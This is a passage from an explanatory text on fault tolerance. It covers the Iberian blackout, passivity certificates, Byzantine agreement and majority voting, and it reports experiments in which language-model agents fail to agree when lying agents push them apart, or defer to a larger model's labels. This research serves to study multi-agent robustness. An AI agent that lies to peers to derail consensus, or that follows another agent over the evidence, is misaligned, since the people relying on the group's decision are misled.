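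The margin would have been 2,758 MW with the conventional plants that were running two days later, including five gas units in Andalusia. Rouco concludes that the blackout happened because too few plants with dynamic voltage control were running in the south and centre. The utilities Endesa and Iberdrola, which commissioned this work, have an interest in that conclusion because Red Eléctrica puts much of the blame on conventional plants that were running but did not perform as required.

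### The panel's causes and recommendations

The panel did not choose between these explanations. In ENTSO-E's summary, the blackout resulted from "a combination of many interacting factors". They include:

- Renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage.
- Several large conventional plants met their reactive power targets less than 75 per cent of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and falling short had no financial consequences.
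- Operators switched shunt reactors by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- The permitted grid voltage was very close to the voltage at which plants could disconnect.
- Many protection relays had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid.
- Small solar installations, mostly on rooftops, disconnected without the operators being able to see or control them.
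- The oscillations led operators to take measures that raised the voltage.

The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel also found through simulation that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe even with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in frequency. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes this finding in response to the popular explanation that the grid lacked inertia. It also rejects the claim that there was simply too much renewable energy. Renewable plants can control voltage, but Spain did not require them to, and a rule change that Red Eléctrica had requested was still awaiting approval.

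Most of the recommendations address particular steps in the chain of events. The panel wants renewable plants to control voltage wherever possible, and shunt reactors to switch automatically. EPRI notes that the French grid operator already switches about half of its comparable equipment this way. Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, as other European countries do. Operators should check relay settings and investigate every unexpected trip on ordinary days, to find bad settings before an emergency. New small solar installations should be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage, and defence plans should respond to fast voltage changes as well as to low frequency.

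Other recommendations concern recovery. Voice communication failed at some plants and local network companies during the blackout, which slowed restoration, so the panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup communication that does not rely on public networks. It also recommends realistic tests every three years for plants that can start without outside power. All these recommendations are voluntary.

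### Passivity as a local certificate

The recommendations should make another cascade less likely, but they do not prove that the grid will avoid one. Control theory has a theorem about the whole grid for a narrower property, stability, which means the grid settles down after a disturbance instead of swinging more and more widely. The theorem uses a local certificate, like the quotas in the shelter example.

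The certificate is based on passivity. A device is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has taken in and stored. A spring is passive because it can return only the energy used to compress it. A power plant gives out energy all day, so engineers apply the definition to disturbances, which are deviations from the plant's normal voltage and current. They count only the energy associated with these deviations, a mathematical quantity that need not equal the physical energy in the plant.

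Let S be the disturbance energy stored in a device, which is zero in normal operation and positive otherwise, and let p be the rate at which disturbance energy flows in from the network. The device is passive if S never grows faster than p. The proof that a grid of passive devices is stable has four steps:

1. In each device, the stored energy grows no faster than energy flows in from the network.
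2. The network is also passive, so its stored energy grows no faster than energy flows in from the devices.
3. Energy that leaves a device enters the network, and the reverse, so all these flows add up to zero.
4. The total stored energy therefore cannot grow.

A small disturbance then stays small. If every disturbance also loses energy somewhere, for example as heat in a resistance, it dies out. The proof works for any number of devices, and no device needs information about how the others work inside.

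Many real devices are not passive. A battery charger that holds its power constant draws more current when the voltage falls, which can pull the voltage down further. Such a device has a deficit, meaning it can feed energy into a disturbance. The grid can still be stable if the network drains energy at the connection point at least as quickly as the device feeds it in.

### An example with two devices

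Suppose the voltages at two devices deviate from normal by v₁ and v₂, in convenient units, and each device stores disturbance energy equal to half the square of its deviation. Device 1 drains energy at a rate of v₁². Device 2 has a deficit and adds energy at a rate of v₂². The network drains at least 2v₁² at the first connection and at least 2v₂² at the second.

The total energy then changes at a rate of at most

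−(1 + 2)v₁² + (1 − 2)v₂² = −3v₁² − v₂².

This is negative unless both deviations are zero. For example, if v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 2, the stored energy is 2.5 and is falling at a rate of at least 7. A device passes the local test if its deficit is no greater than the network's surplus of 2 at its connection. A deficit strictly below 2 also ensures that disturbances die out. Device 2 has a deficit of 1, so it passes whatever device 1 does.

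Now suppose that the operator switches off some equipment and the surplus falls to 0.5 at each connection. Device 2 fails the test, because its deficit is greater than 0.5. Yet the grid may still be stable. If a line between the two devices drains another (v₁ − v₂)², the total energy changes at a rate of

−1.5v₁² + 0.5v₂² − (v₁ − v₂)²,

which is negative for every disturbance. For v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 2, it is −0.5. Device 1 and the line together absorb what device 2 adds. The local test is conservative here, because it rejects a device that the grid could safely accept.

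If the line then opens, device 2 is alone with a net deficit of 0.5 and any disturbance at its connection grows, so the rejection would have been useful. A less conservative test could account for the line, but its guarantee would hold only while the line was connected.

### Certificates for real grids

A device's deficit can change with its operating point, which is its present power and voltage. The battery charger's deficit is its power divided by the square of its voltage. At a power of 1, the deficit is 1 when the voltage is 1 and about 1.56 when the voltage falls to 0.8. A certificate that covers all permitted operating points must use the one with the largest deficit, which for this charger is the highest power at the lowest voltage. With a surplus of 2, the charger passes everywhere in its range. Such a certificate remains valid as schedules and voltages change, which would have been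 useful in Spain, where operating conditions changed several times in half an hour.

A laboratory can test a device for passivity without access to its control software, which manufacturers often keep secret. It applies small voltage disturbances at many frequencies and measures the current that flows in response. A simple linear device that is stable on its own passes if it absorbs energy, on average, at every frequency. The same test could apply to a plant controller or to equipment run by an AI agent that shifts electricity demand. The result is reliable only for the range of conditions tested, and a software update can invalidate it.

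Researchers often test stability conditions in simulations of a standard 39-bus model of the New England grid, which has ten generators. A bus is a point where lines, plants or consumers connect. A simulation cannot replace the proof, but it can show whether realistic devices can meet a condition while remaining useful for other purposes.

Grid codes, the technical rules that devices must meet to connect, would be an obvious place for such a certificate. The owner of a new plant could show that it passes without needing a detailed model of every other plant. In return, the grid operator would have to maintain the promised surplus at every connection, which may be hard because high-voltage lines have little resistance and so drain little energy. The Spanish rules on reactive power also show that an obligation is of limited use without checks or penalties.

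The network's condition can also change substantially. Rouco reports that about 35 per cent of the length of the 400 kV network in central and southern Spain was out of service at 9:00 on the day of the blackout. Operators had disconnected most of these lines because a lightly loaded line raises the voltage. Reconnecting lines later helped to damp the oscillations but raised the voltage again. A certificate that assumed all lines were connected would not have applied that morning.

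### Would certificates have prevented the blackout?

Certificates might have helped with the oscillations. Power Magazine reports that the panel traced the faster one to instability in power electronics in southern Spain. If that instability came from devices interacting through the grid, a valid certificate for all of them would have ruled it out. Red Eléctrica, however, suspects a malfunction inside one solar plant, which a certificate would not cover because it applies only to a controller that is working properly.

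For the slower oscillation, stability alone is too weak a requirement. Rouco estimates that its damping was about 1 per cent, but Spanish rules require 5 per cent. At 0.2 Hz, an oscillation takes about 55 seconds to shrink by half with 1 per cent damping and 11 seconds with 5 per cent. Both are stable, so a basic passivity certificate would allow either.

These certificates mostly don't cover the cascade. They usually concern small disturbances around one operating point, but the voltage in Spain was moving steadily to a new one. A grid can be stable at 437 kV and still lose every plant whose relay trips at 435 kV. Each trip also changes the system. If all the remaining devices are passive, they still pass the test, and the smaller grid is stable around its new operating point, if it has one. But the certificates don't guarantee that the new voltage will stay below the next relay's limit,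 so in principle every device could keep its certificate until it disconnected.

To rule out the cascade, engineers would need a safety property about the voltage itself. Suppose operators keep the grid at or below 420 kV, and no plant disconnects below 440 kV. Suppose also that, while all plants stay connected, outside events can raise the voltage by at most 15 kV before reactors and generators bring it down. The voltage then never exceeds 435 kV, so no plant trips.

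The argument is circular, because the plants stay connected as long as the voltage is below 440 kV, and the voltage stays below 440 kV as long as the plants are connected. It is still sound, for the same reason as Lamport's example of two components that copy each other's zeros. A plant disconnecting and the voltage reaching 440 kV can each happen only after the other, so neither can happen first.

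The panel's recommendations on voltage limits and relay settings would bring Spain closer to these conditions. The 15 kV limit is the hardest to justify because it depends on how much reactive power the grid can absorb nearby and how quickly. It also has to allow for rooftop solar installations that operators still cannot monitor and that may disconnect well below 440 kV.

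## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty

Each protection relay in Spain acted on its own voltage reading and never had to agree with the others. Other decisions are safe only if all agents make the same one. Suppose a flood leaves a town with one single-lane bridge. A coordinator, A, decides whether traffic crosses it eastwards or westwards. Two dispatchers, B at the west end and C at the east end, then send buses across or hold them back. If B acts on "east" and C acts on "west", their buses meet head-on.

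If every agent works, A only has to tell the others its order. That is not enough if a faulty agent can give B and C different orders. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem as one of generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. They must all attack or all retreat, although some may be traitors.

An agent with a crash fault just stops, while one with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different agents. Byzantine faults can occur without malice. A damaged sensor can put out a borderline signal that one computer reads as 0 and another as 1, and even a working clock can give two computers different times if they read it just as it changes.

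An agent that follows the agreed procedure, or protocol, counts as honest here, even if it is mistaken about the flood. Gilbert and Lynch (2012), in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, list three requirements for reaching a common decision:

- Agreement: all honest agents choose the same value.
- Validity: the value comes from the agents' inputs. On the bridge, this means that if A is honest, the honest dispatchers follow A's order.
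- Termination: every honest agent eventually decides.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. A protocol that always chooses "east" violates only validity. If no agent ever decides, only termination fails.

### Three agents and one liar

No protocol can meet these requirements with three agents if one of them may be faulty. Suppose dispatchers B and C compare what they heard from A. In one case, A is honest and sends "east" to both, but C is faulty and tells B the order was "west". Validity requires B to choose "east".

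In another case, A is faulty and sends "east" to B and "west" to C, who each truthfully tell the other what they heard. B has received the same messages as before, so B must again choose "east". But C has heard "west" from A and "east" from B, just as if A were honest and B were lying, so C must choose "west", and the two honest dispatchers' buses collide.

Asking more questions doesn't help, because the faulty agent can keep its story consistent. Accepting rough agreement, such as on a departure time to within ten minutes, doesn't help either. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They had published a rigorous proof in 1980.

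### Four agents and the general bound

A fourth agent makes the problem solvable. Suppose D is a police post that controls the approach roads. A sends its order to B, C and D. Each of them tells the other two what it received, then takes the majority of its three values.

If D is faulty, B receives "east" from A, "east" from C and perhaps "west" from D. The majority is "east", and C gets the same result. If A is faulty, it might send "east" to B and C and "west" to D. The other three truthfully report what they received to each other, so they all have the same three values and choose "east". If A sends nothing to one of them, that agent uses a default value.

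In general, n agents can tolerate f Byzantine faults only if n ≥ 3f + 1, so two faults require seven agents and three require ten. The proof that fewer are not enough relies on the fact that three agents cannot tolerate one liar. Suppose six agents had a protocol that tolerated two liars. Three agents could then each simulate two of the six. One liar among the three would control only two simulated agents, which the protocol tolerates, so three agents could tolerate one liar, which is a contradiction.

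The protocol of Lamport and colleagues works for every n that meets the bound, but it requires many messages, sent over f + 1 rounds. With ten agents, up to three of which may lie, passing on a single order takes four rounds, with up to 3,024 messages in the last round alone.

This guarantee covers every lie the faulty agents could tell, but it depends on assumptions about communication. Every message between honest agents must arrive intact, and the receiver must know who sent it and notice if an expected message is missing. To detect a missing message, agents need synchronised clocks and a known limit on how long a message can take. Computer scientists call such a system synchronous.

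The number of faults must also stay within f, and a broken line between two honest agents counts as a fault because it looks the same as a fault in one of them. With four agents, f is 1, so after a single cut cable the system can't tolerate another fault. If all four run the same defective software, the number of faults exceeds f at once.

Unforgeable signatures change the bound. If A signs its orders, C can't claim that A ordered "west" without showing A's signature on that order. If A signs both orders, B and C exchange them, see that A is faulty, and apply the same default. Three agents can then tolerate one liar, and a larger group can tolerate any number, as long as the honest agents can still reach each other in time. With signatures, a broken line removes a route for messages but doesn't count as a fault. A faulty agent could still forge a signature by luck, so the guarantee is probabilistic,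 but designers can make the probability of forgery as small as they like.

### When messages have no time limit

The limit on message times may be the first assumption to fail in a flood, as networks lose power and everyone tries to call at once. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that without such a limit, no deterministic protocol, meaning one without random choices, can guarantee that the agents ever reach agreement. This holds even if no agent lies, every message eventually arrives intact, and at most one agent crashes.

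The proof concerns undecided states, from which both outcomes are still possible. It first shows that some starting state is undecided. Suppose three agents vote on the direction of traffic. Changing their votes from "east" to "west" one at a time gives four starting states. If every state had a fixed outcome, the outcome would switch somewhere along this row, between two states that differ in only one agent's vote. But if that agent crashes before it sends anything, the others can't tell the two states apart, so they must reach the same outcome in both.

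The proof then shows that unlucky delays can keep the system undecided forever. For the agents to decide, some step must settle the outcome, such as C receiving one message before another. But suppose C falls silent before any other agent learns which message came first. The others must decide without C, since it may have crashed, so their decision can't depend on the order in which C received the messages. Fischer and colleagues use this to show that the system can always deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still be undecided. Repeating this gives an endless sequence of events in which every message arrives but no agent decides.

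No agent crashes in that scenario, but the possibility of a crash is enough, because nobody can tell a crashed agent from a slow one. If C is silent, B can wait, perhaps forever, or send its buses and risk meeting C's.

Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of reaching agreement in practice. A protocol that uses random choices can reach a decision with probability 1, though with no fixed deadline. They also gave a deterministic protocol for cases where all crashes happen before it starts and more than half the agents are still working. Agents that the flood has already disabled are therefore easier to cope with than one that fails while the protocol is running.

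### When the network splits

A flood can also cut a network into two parts that can't communicate. In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed that a service must then give up either consistency or availability. Consistency means every answer is one that a single central server could have given, and availability means every request eventually gets an answer.

Gilbert and Lynch give a short proof. Suppose a server at each end of the bridge stores the current direction of traffic, and the link between them fails. A then sets the direction on the west server to "east" or "west". When C asks the east server, that server has the same information in both cases, however long it waits. It can either answer and risk being wrong, or not answer.

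Designers choose according to which failure does more harm. Google's Chubby, a service that helps other programs coordinate their access to shared data, stops working if its servers lose contact with each other. Web caches, which keep copies of pages near their readers, instead always deliver a page, but it may be out of date. Stopping is better for the direction of the bridge, because a wrong answer can kill people while a missing one delays them. An old list of open shelters is probably better than none.

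Intermediate choices are also possible. Gilbert and Lynch describe an airline booking system that accepts an old count of free seats while the aircraft is mostly empty, but requires a more accurate count as the aircraft fills. The flood shelter quotas avoid the problem until they run out, because using them requires no messages.

### Safety always, progress later

Most practical protocols now use a compromise from *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988). Agreement and validity hold no matter how late messages arrive, but termination is guaranteed only if, from some unknown moment on, messages arrive within a time limit for long enough to complete the protocol.

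In such a protocol, an agent proposes a value and decides on it only after enough agents have confirmed that they have adopted it. With four agents, at most one of which may lie, three confirmations are enough, including the proposer's own. Two different values can't both get three confirmations in the same round, because any two groups of three share at least two agents, at least one of these is honest, and an honest agent confirms only one value per round. Further rules prevent a later round from overturning a value that already has enough confirmations. If one agent is silent, the other three can still decide. If the network splits into two pairs, neither pair can decide, so no agent sends a bus.

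This compromise makes signatures less useful. Dwork and colleagues prove that the agents again need n ≥ 3f + 1, even if they sign every message. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, vote on the direction, and A is faulty. B must be able to decide with A alone, because C might be the faulty one and stay silent forever. C must be able to do the same in case B is faulty. If the messages between B and C are late, A can tell B that it supports "east" and tell C that it supports "west". The signed messages that prove A's deceit then reach B and C only after both have decided. If agents may crash but never lie, 2f + 1 agents are enough.

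If messages can take longer than eight minutes, no protocol can guarantee a decision in time for an ambulance that must cross within eight minutes. The agents therefore also need a plan that works without messages. They could agree before the flood that traffic runs east in even hours and west in odd ones, with a long enough gap before each change of direction for the bridge to clear. Safety then depends on the dispatchers' clocks agreeing closely enough and on no bus breaking down on the bridge.

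### Language models that negotiate a number

These theorems assume that honest agents follow a protocol exactly. An agent that uses a large language model is usually instructed in ordinary language and composes each message itself, so it may not follow any protocol, even if it is well-intentioned. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how well such agents reach agreement.

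In the ETH Zurich experiment, each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sends all the others a proposed number and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes to stop or continue. The run ends when at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it. The agents have no reason to prefer any particular number, and every message arrives on time.

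The agents used Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two fairly small models from 2025, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Only 41.6 per cent of the 600 runs without malicious agents succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8 per cent. Success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen. The larger model's success rate was 75.4 per cent when the instructions didn't warn that some agents might be malicious and 59.1 per cent when they did, although no agents were malicious in either case.

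This task is easy for a conventional program. Every agent sees the same list of numbers, so they can all adopt the lowest one and stop after one round. The failures were therefore not due to any theoretical limit.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four liars to eight honest agents that used the larger model. The liars were weaker than Byzantine agents, because they had to send the same message to everyone, but even one made the success rate collapse. Most failed runs reached the 50-round limit without a decision, which is a failure of termination. The agents rarely settled on an invalid number, which would be a failure of safety.

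The stopping rule made stalling easy, because when four liars all vote to continue, a run can end only if all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round. No protocol could guarantee that the chosen number came from an honest agent when liars are present, because a liar can behave exactly like an honest agent with a different starting number. However, this explains few of the failures, since most were stalls.

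Berdoz and colleagues tested only one strategy for the lying agents and two models from the same family, so the percentages may be a poor guide to how stronger models would perform. Even a high success rate in such tests would not be a worst-case guarantee.

### Discarding extreme values

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether an older method from control theory could help agents agree. Fifteen honest agents, all using the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had to end with the same whole number, which could be any from 0 to 50. Dishonest agents tried to push some of them toward higher numbers and others toward lower ones.

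With fifteen honest agents, a suitable protocol can tolerate up to seven liars, since the total of 22 agents meets the required minimum of 3 × 7 + 1. The language models often failed with far fewer liars. With six, they failed every trial in the ten-trial tests, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a successful protocol exists but not that every group of agents will follow one.

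Anand and Pappas then give each non-faulty agent a filter. If up to f agents may be faulty, the filter discards the f highest and f lowest numbers before passing the rest to the agent. The idea comes from *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986), which combined it with a fixed rule for averaging the remaining numbers.

Suppose A, B and C are honest and propose opening a floodgate by 10, 20 and 30 centimetres. D is a liar and sends 0 to A, 25 to B and 50 to C. Each honest agent discards the highest and lowest of its four values, including its own, and averages the other two:

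| Agent | Four values | Values kept | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20 | 15 |
| B | 10, 20, 25, 30 | 20, 25 | 22.5 |
| C | 10, 20, 30, 50 | 20, 30 | 25 |

The honest values were 20 centimetres apart and are now 10 apart. D can't make them end up further apart than that, because one of the two values kept is always 20, the middle honest value, and the other is always between 10 and 30, so the average is always between 15 and 25. The same argument applies in every round, so the difference at least halves each time and falls below one centimetre after at most five rounds. The filter doesn't have to identify the faulty agent. B even used D's value of 25, but any value that passes the filter is within the range of the honest values, which limits its effect.

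If the agents averaged all four values instead, D could prevent them from ever agreeing. A and C would receive the same three honest values, but D would send 0 to A and 50 to C, so their averages would differ by 12.5 in every round.

Dolev and colleagues also found a version that works without any time limit on messages, if the total number of agents is more than five times the number that might lie. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out because the agents' values only have to be within a chosen distance of each other, not identical. This could work for deciding how far to open a floodgate, but not for deciding whether traffic on a bridge runs east or west, because there is no option in between.

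The filter was very effective for the language models. In the following test by Anand and Pappas, it always discarded the six highest and six lowest values, regardless of how many agents lied. Each percentage comes from only ten trials.

| Liars | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the number of faulty agents. The filter helped even when no agents were faulty, although all the values it discarded then came from working agents.

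These experimental results are not a formal guarantee, because the theorem of Dolev and colleagues requires agents to average the remaining values by a fixed rule, and here the language model still chose the next number. The filter probably kept working with more liars than the theory allows because the liars didn't know about it and proposed extreme values, which it is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer liar could evade it by staying within the range of the honest agents' values. To get a guarantee, a designer could let the language model propose the first number and leave the rest to a conventional program.

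The benefit also depends on who can communicate with whom. The table is for complete graphs, in which every agent hears from every other. In another dense network, with some links missing, the filter added little when there were few enough liars for the theory to apply, because the agents usually succeeded without it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a larger experiment in which researchers introduced faults into messages between AI agents. Groups with a flat structure still completed 53 per cent of their tasks, because correct information could take another route. Groups that worked in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3 per cent.

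Most messages between AI agents, such as written plans, are not numbers, so agents cannot discard the highest and lowest values. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives more weight to answers the agents are confident in. Its results are also more favourable than those of the number games. Agents based on language models were more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional agents, and did better in several types of network. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that the weighting relies on liars to report their confidence honestly. In its own method, each agent judges the answers it receives, and conditions on the network limit the liars' influence.

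### Agreement on the wrong answer

Agreement means only that all honest agents choose the same thing. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that if a faulty sensor supplies meaningless data, their protocol guarantees only that every computer uses the same meaningless data. The filter has a similar limit. It keeps the floodgate opening between 10 and 30 centimetres because the honest agents proposed values in that range, but if the river requires 60, they will agree on an opening that is far too small.

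Language models may also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Sayed (2026) reports that groups of models usually converged after discussing a topic, but their final opinion depended mainly on the topic and the model's biases, and hardly at all on the agents' initial opinions. Such a group can satisfy agreement and still fail validity, which requires the decision to be based on the agents' inputs.

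*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed twelve agents using a larger model with twelve using a smaller one from the same family, and started each half with a different label. The larger model's label won between 67 per cent (GPT-5) and 83 per cent (Qwen 3.5) of the time. Deferring to the larger model may be sensible if it knows more, but all 24 agents can then adopt its mistakes.

Whether an agreed answer is correct depends on where the agents got their information and whether they share the same errors. If A is honest but has an old map, every dispatcher will agree on "east", and the buses will cross the bridge without colliding but then drive onto a flooded road.

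## Deciding by majority vote: redundant programs and committees of AI models

When decision-makers form their own judgements, a majority vote may be right more often than any one of them. Engineers have used majority voting in railway signalling and aircraft, and developers now use it for AI models that check facts or review code. How much a vote helps depends on how often the voters are wrong at the same time. If bus dispatchers all use the same old map, for example, agreeing on a route won't keep their buses off a flooded road.

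### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the first theorem about majority votes in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it concerns questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct, and it makes two assumptions:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.
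- Independence: knowing whether some voters are right gives no information about whether the others are.

The probability that the majority is right then rises with each pair of added voters and approaches certainty.

Suppose five agents judge whether a bridge is safe, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong if three or more agents are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

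10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 per cent. A single agent errs in 10 per cent of cases, and a committee of nine in only about 0.09 per cent. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a general upper limit on the error of n independent voters, e^(−2n(p − ½)²), where p is the probability that each is right. By this formula, 65 such agents would be wrong less than once in a billion cases.

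Now suppose that a shared flaw, such as the old map, makes all five agents wrong in 5 per cent of cases. Each agent is still right 90 per cent of the time overall, so it errs in about 5.3 per cent of the remaining cases. If these other errors are independent, they rarely produce a wrong majority, but the shared flaw always does. The majority therefore errs in about 5.1 per cent of all cases, six times as often as before. Adding more agents with the same flaw can't bring this below 5 per cent. Measuring each agent's accuracy separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because it is 90 per cent in both examples.

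Voters can make correlated errors even if they never communicate. Jurors hear the same witnesses and may all be tired from the same hot courtroom. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that Condorcet's two assumptions, competence and independence, are rarely justified together. In the example of the agents, they are competent on average, but their errors are not independent. Separating the cases with the flaw from those without it makes the votes independent within each group, but the agents are not competent in the first group, where they are always wrong.

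Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that voters tend to be competent. Voters may do worse than chance on some problems, provided they do better than chance by the same amount at least as often. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but not infallible. Aksu similarly shows that a shared cause of error leaves a minimum error rate, however large the group, only if it can push the voters' accuracy below chance. If fog reduced each agent's accuracy from 95 to 60 per cent, a large enough committee could still overcome it.

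### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program, and the system follows the majority of the outputs. The hope is that they will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs, nine written by students at the University of Virginia and eighteen by students at the University of California, Irvine.

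Each program had to analyse simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. All the students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the 28th program's.

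The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of the tests, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input. If the programs have failure rates p₁ to p₂₇ and fail independently, the probability that none fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

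The probability P₁ that exactly one fails is calculated similarly, and the probability of a joint failure is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If failures were independent, the observed failure rates would imply about 126 joint failures in a million tests. There were 1,255, about ten times as many. That is 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

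The students' common background does not explain this well, because all the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

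Voting still made the system more reliable. On average, a committee of three programs failed at a rate of 0.00004, about one eighteenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, the committee's rate would have been about 0.000001. No more than eight programs ever failed on the same test, so any committee of 17 would have produced a correct majority in all one million tests. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that more programs might provide the required reliability, as long as engineers allowed for joint failures when they calculated it.

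### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, criticised the experiment for years, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics blamed a casual programming process and considered 200 tests too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only decided which programs could enter the experiment. The programs also failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. The critics also complained that the six-page specification left little room for different designs. Knight and Leveson argued that it left more room, because it was short and described only what the program should do, while the critics' 64-page specification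 also prescribed algorithms.

The critics also objected to counting every joint failure, because if three programs give three different wrong answers, there is no wrong majority. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Whether that is true depends on what the system can do when its programs disagree. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their results differed, so a disagreement delayed trains but didn't endanger them. An interceptor has no such safe default, because failing to launch may be as harmful as launching by mistake.

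Finally, the critics reported that their own study had found very few identical faults. But different faults can make programs fail on the same difficult input, and Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the critics had tested whether their programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

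The experiment showed only that independence failed for one small program, as its authors repeatedly emphasised. It did not show that redundancy is useless, but it shifted the burden of proof to engineers who multiply the failure rates of separate programs. They need evidence that the programs fail independently, and writing them separately does not provide it.

### Committees of language models

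Companies often train language models on similar data, so even models from different companies may share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies answer three sets of 1,000 questions. In two sets, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they had to choose the more plausible of two explanations. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

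On the first set, the vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. In a simulation with independent errors, the vote was right about 94 per cent of the time. On the other two sets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models agreed on 319 questions in the first set, and 9.1 per cent of these unanimous answers were wrong. With independent errors, only about 0.02 per cent of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

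Using models from different companies helped little. The two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the questions were ambiguous enough for people to disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with 15 models, some of them newer, on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When several models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

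The comparison puts voting at a slight disadvantage, because the weakest model scored only 0.577 and its vote counted as much as the best model's. But unequal ability explains only part of the result, because if models with the same individual scores had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

Voting still barely helped among smaller models of similar ability. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points. No group that debated before deciding did better than its strongest member alone.

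On 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but counting votes could not identify which one. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that examines the agents' reasoning instead. It finds the steps at which their arguments diverge, and another model compares the evidence for each side at that point. With small models, this was about three percentage points more accurate on average than majority voting. In one set of school mathematics problems, it recovered the right answer in 65 per cent of the cases where only a minority of agents had it, while a majority vote by definition recovers none. The auditing model can also make mistakes, including ones it shares with the agents it checks.

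### The effective size of a committee

Kohli summarises the shared errors with a formula from survey statistics. If n agents have errors with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the effective size of the committee is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The correlation ρ is 0 if errors are independent, which gives an effective size of n, and 1 if the agents always err together, which gives an effective size of 1. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 on the first set of questions, so the nine models had an effective size of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The effective size stays below 1/ρ, or about 2.6, no matter how many models with this correlation are added. In the earlier example with the old map, the correlation is about 0.47, so the five agents have an effective size of 1.7.

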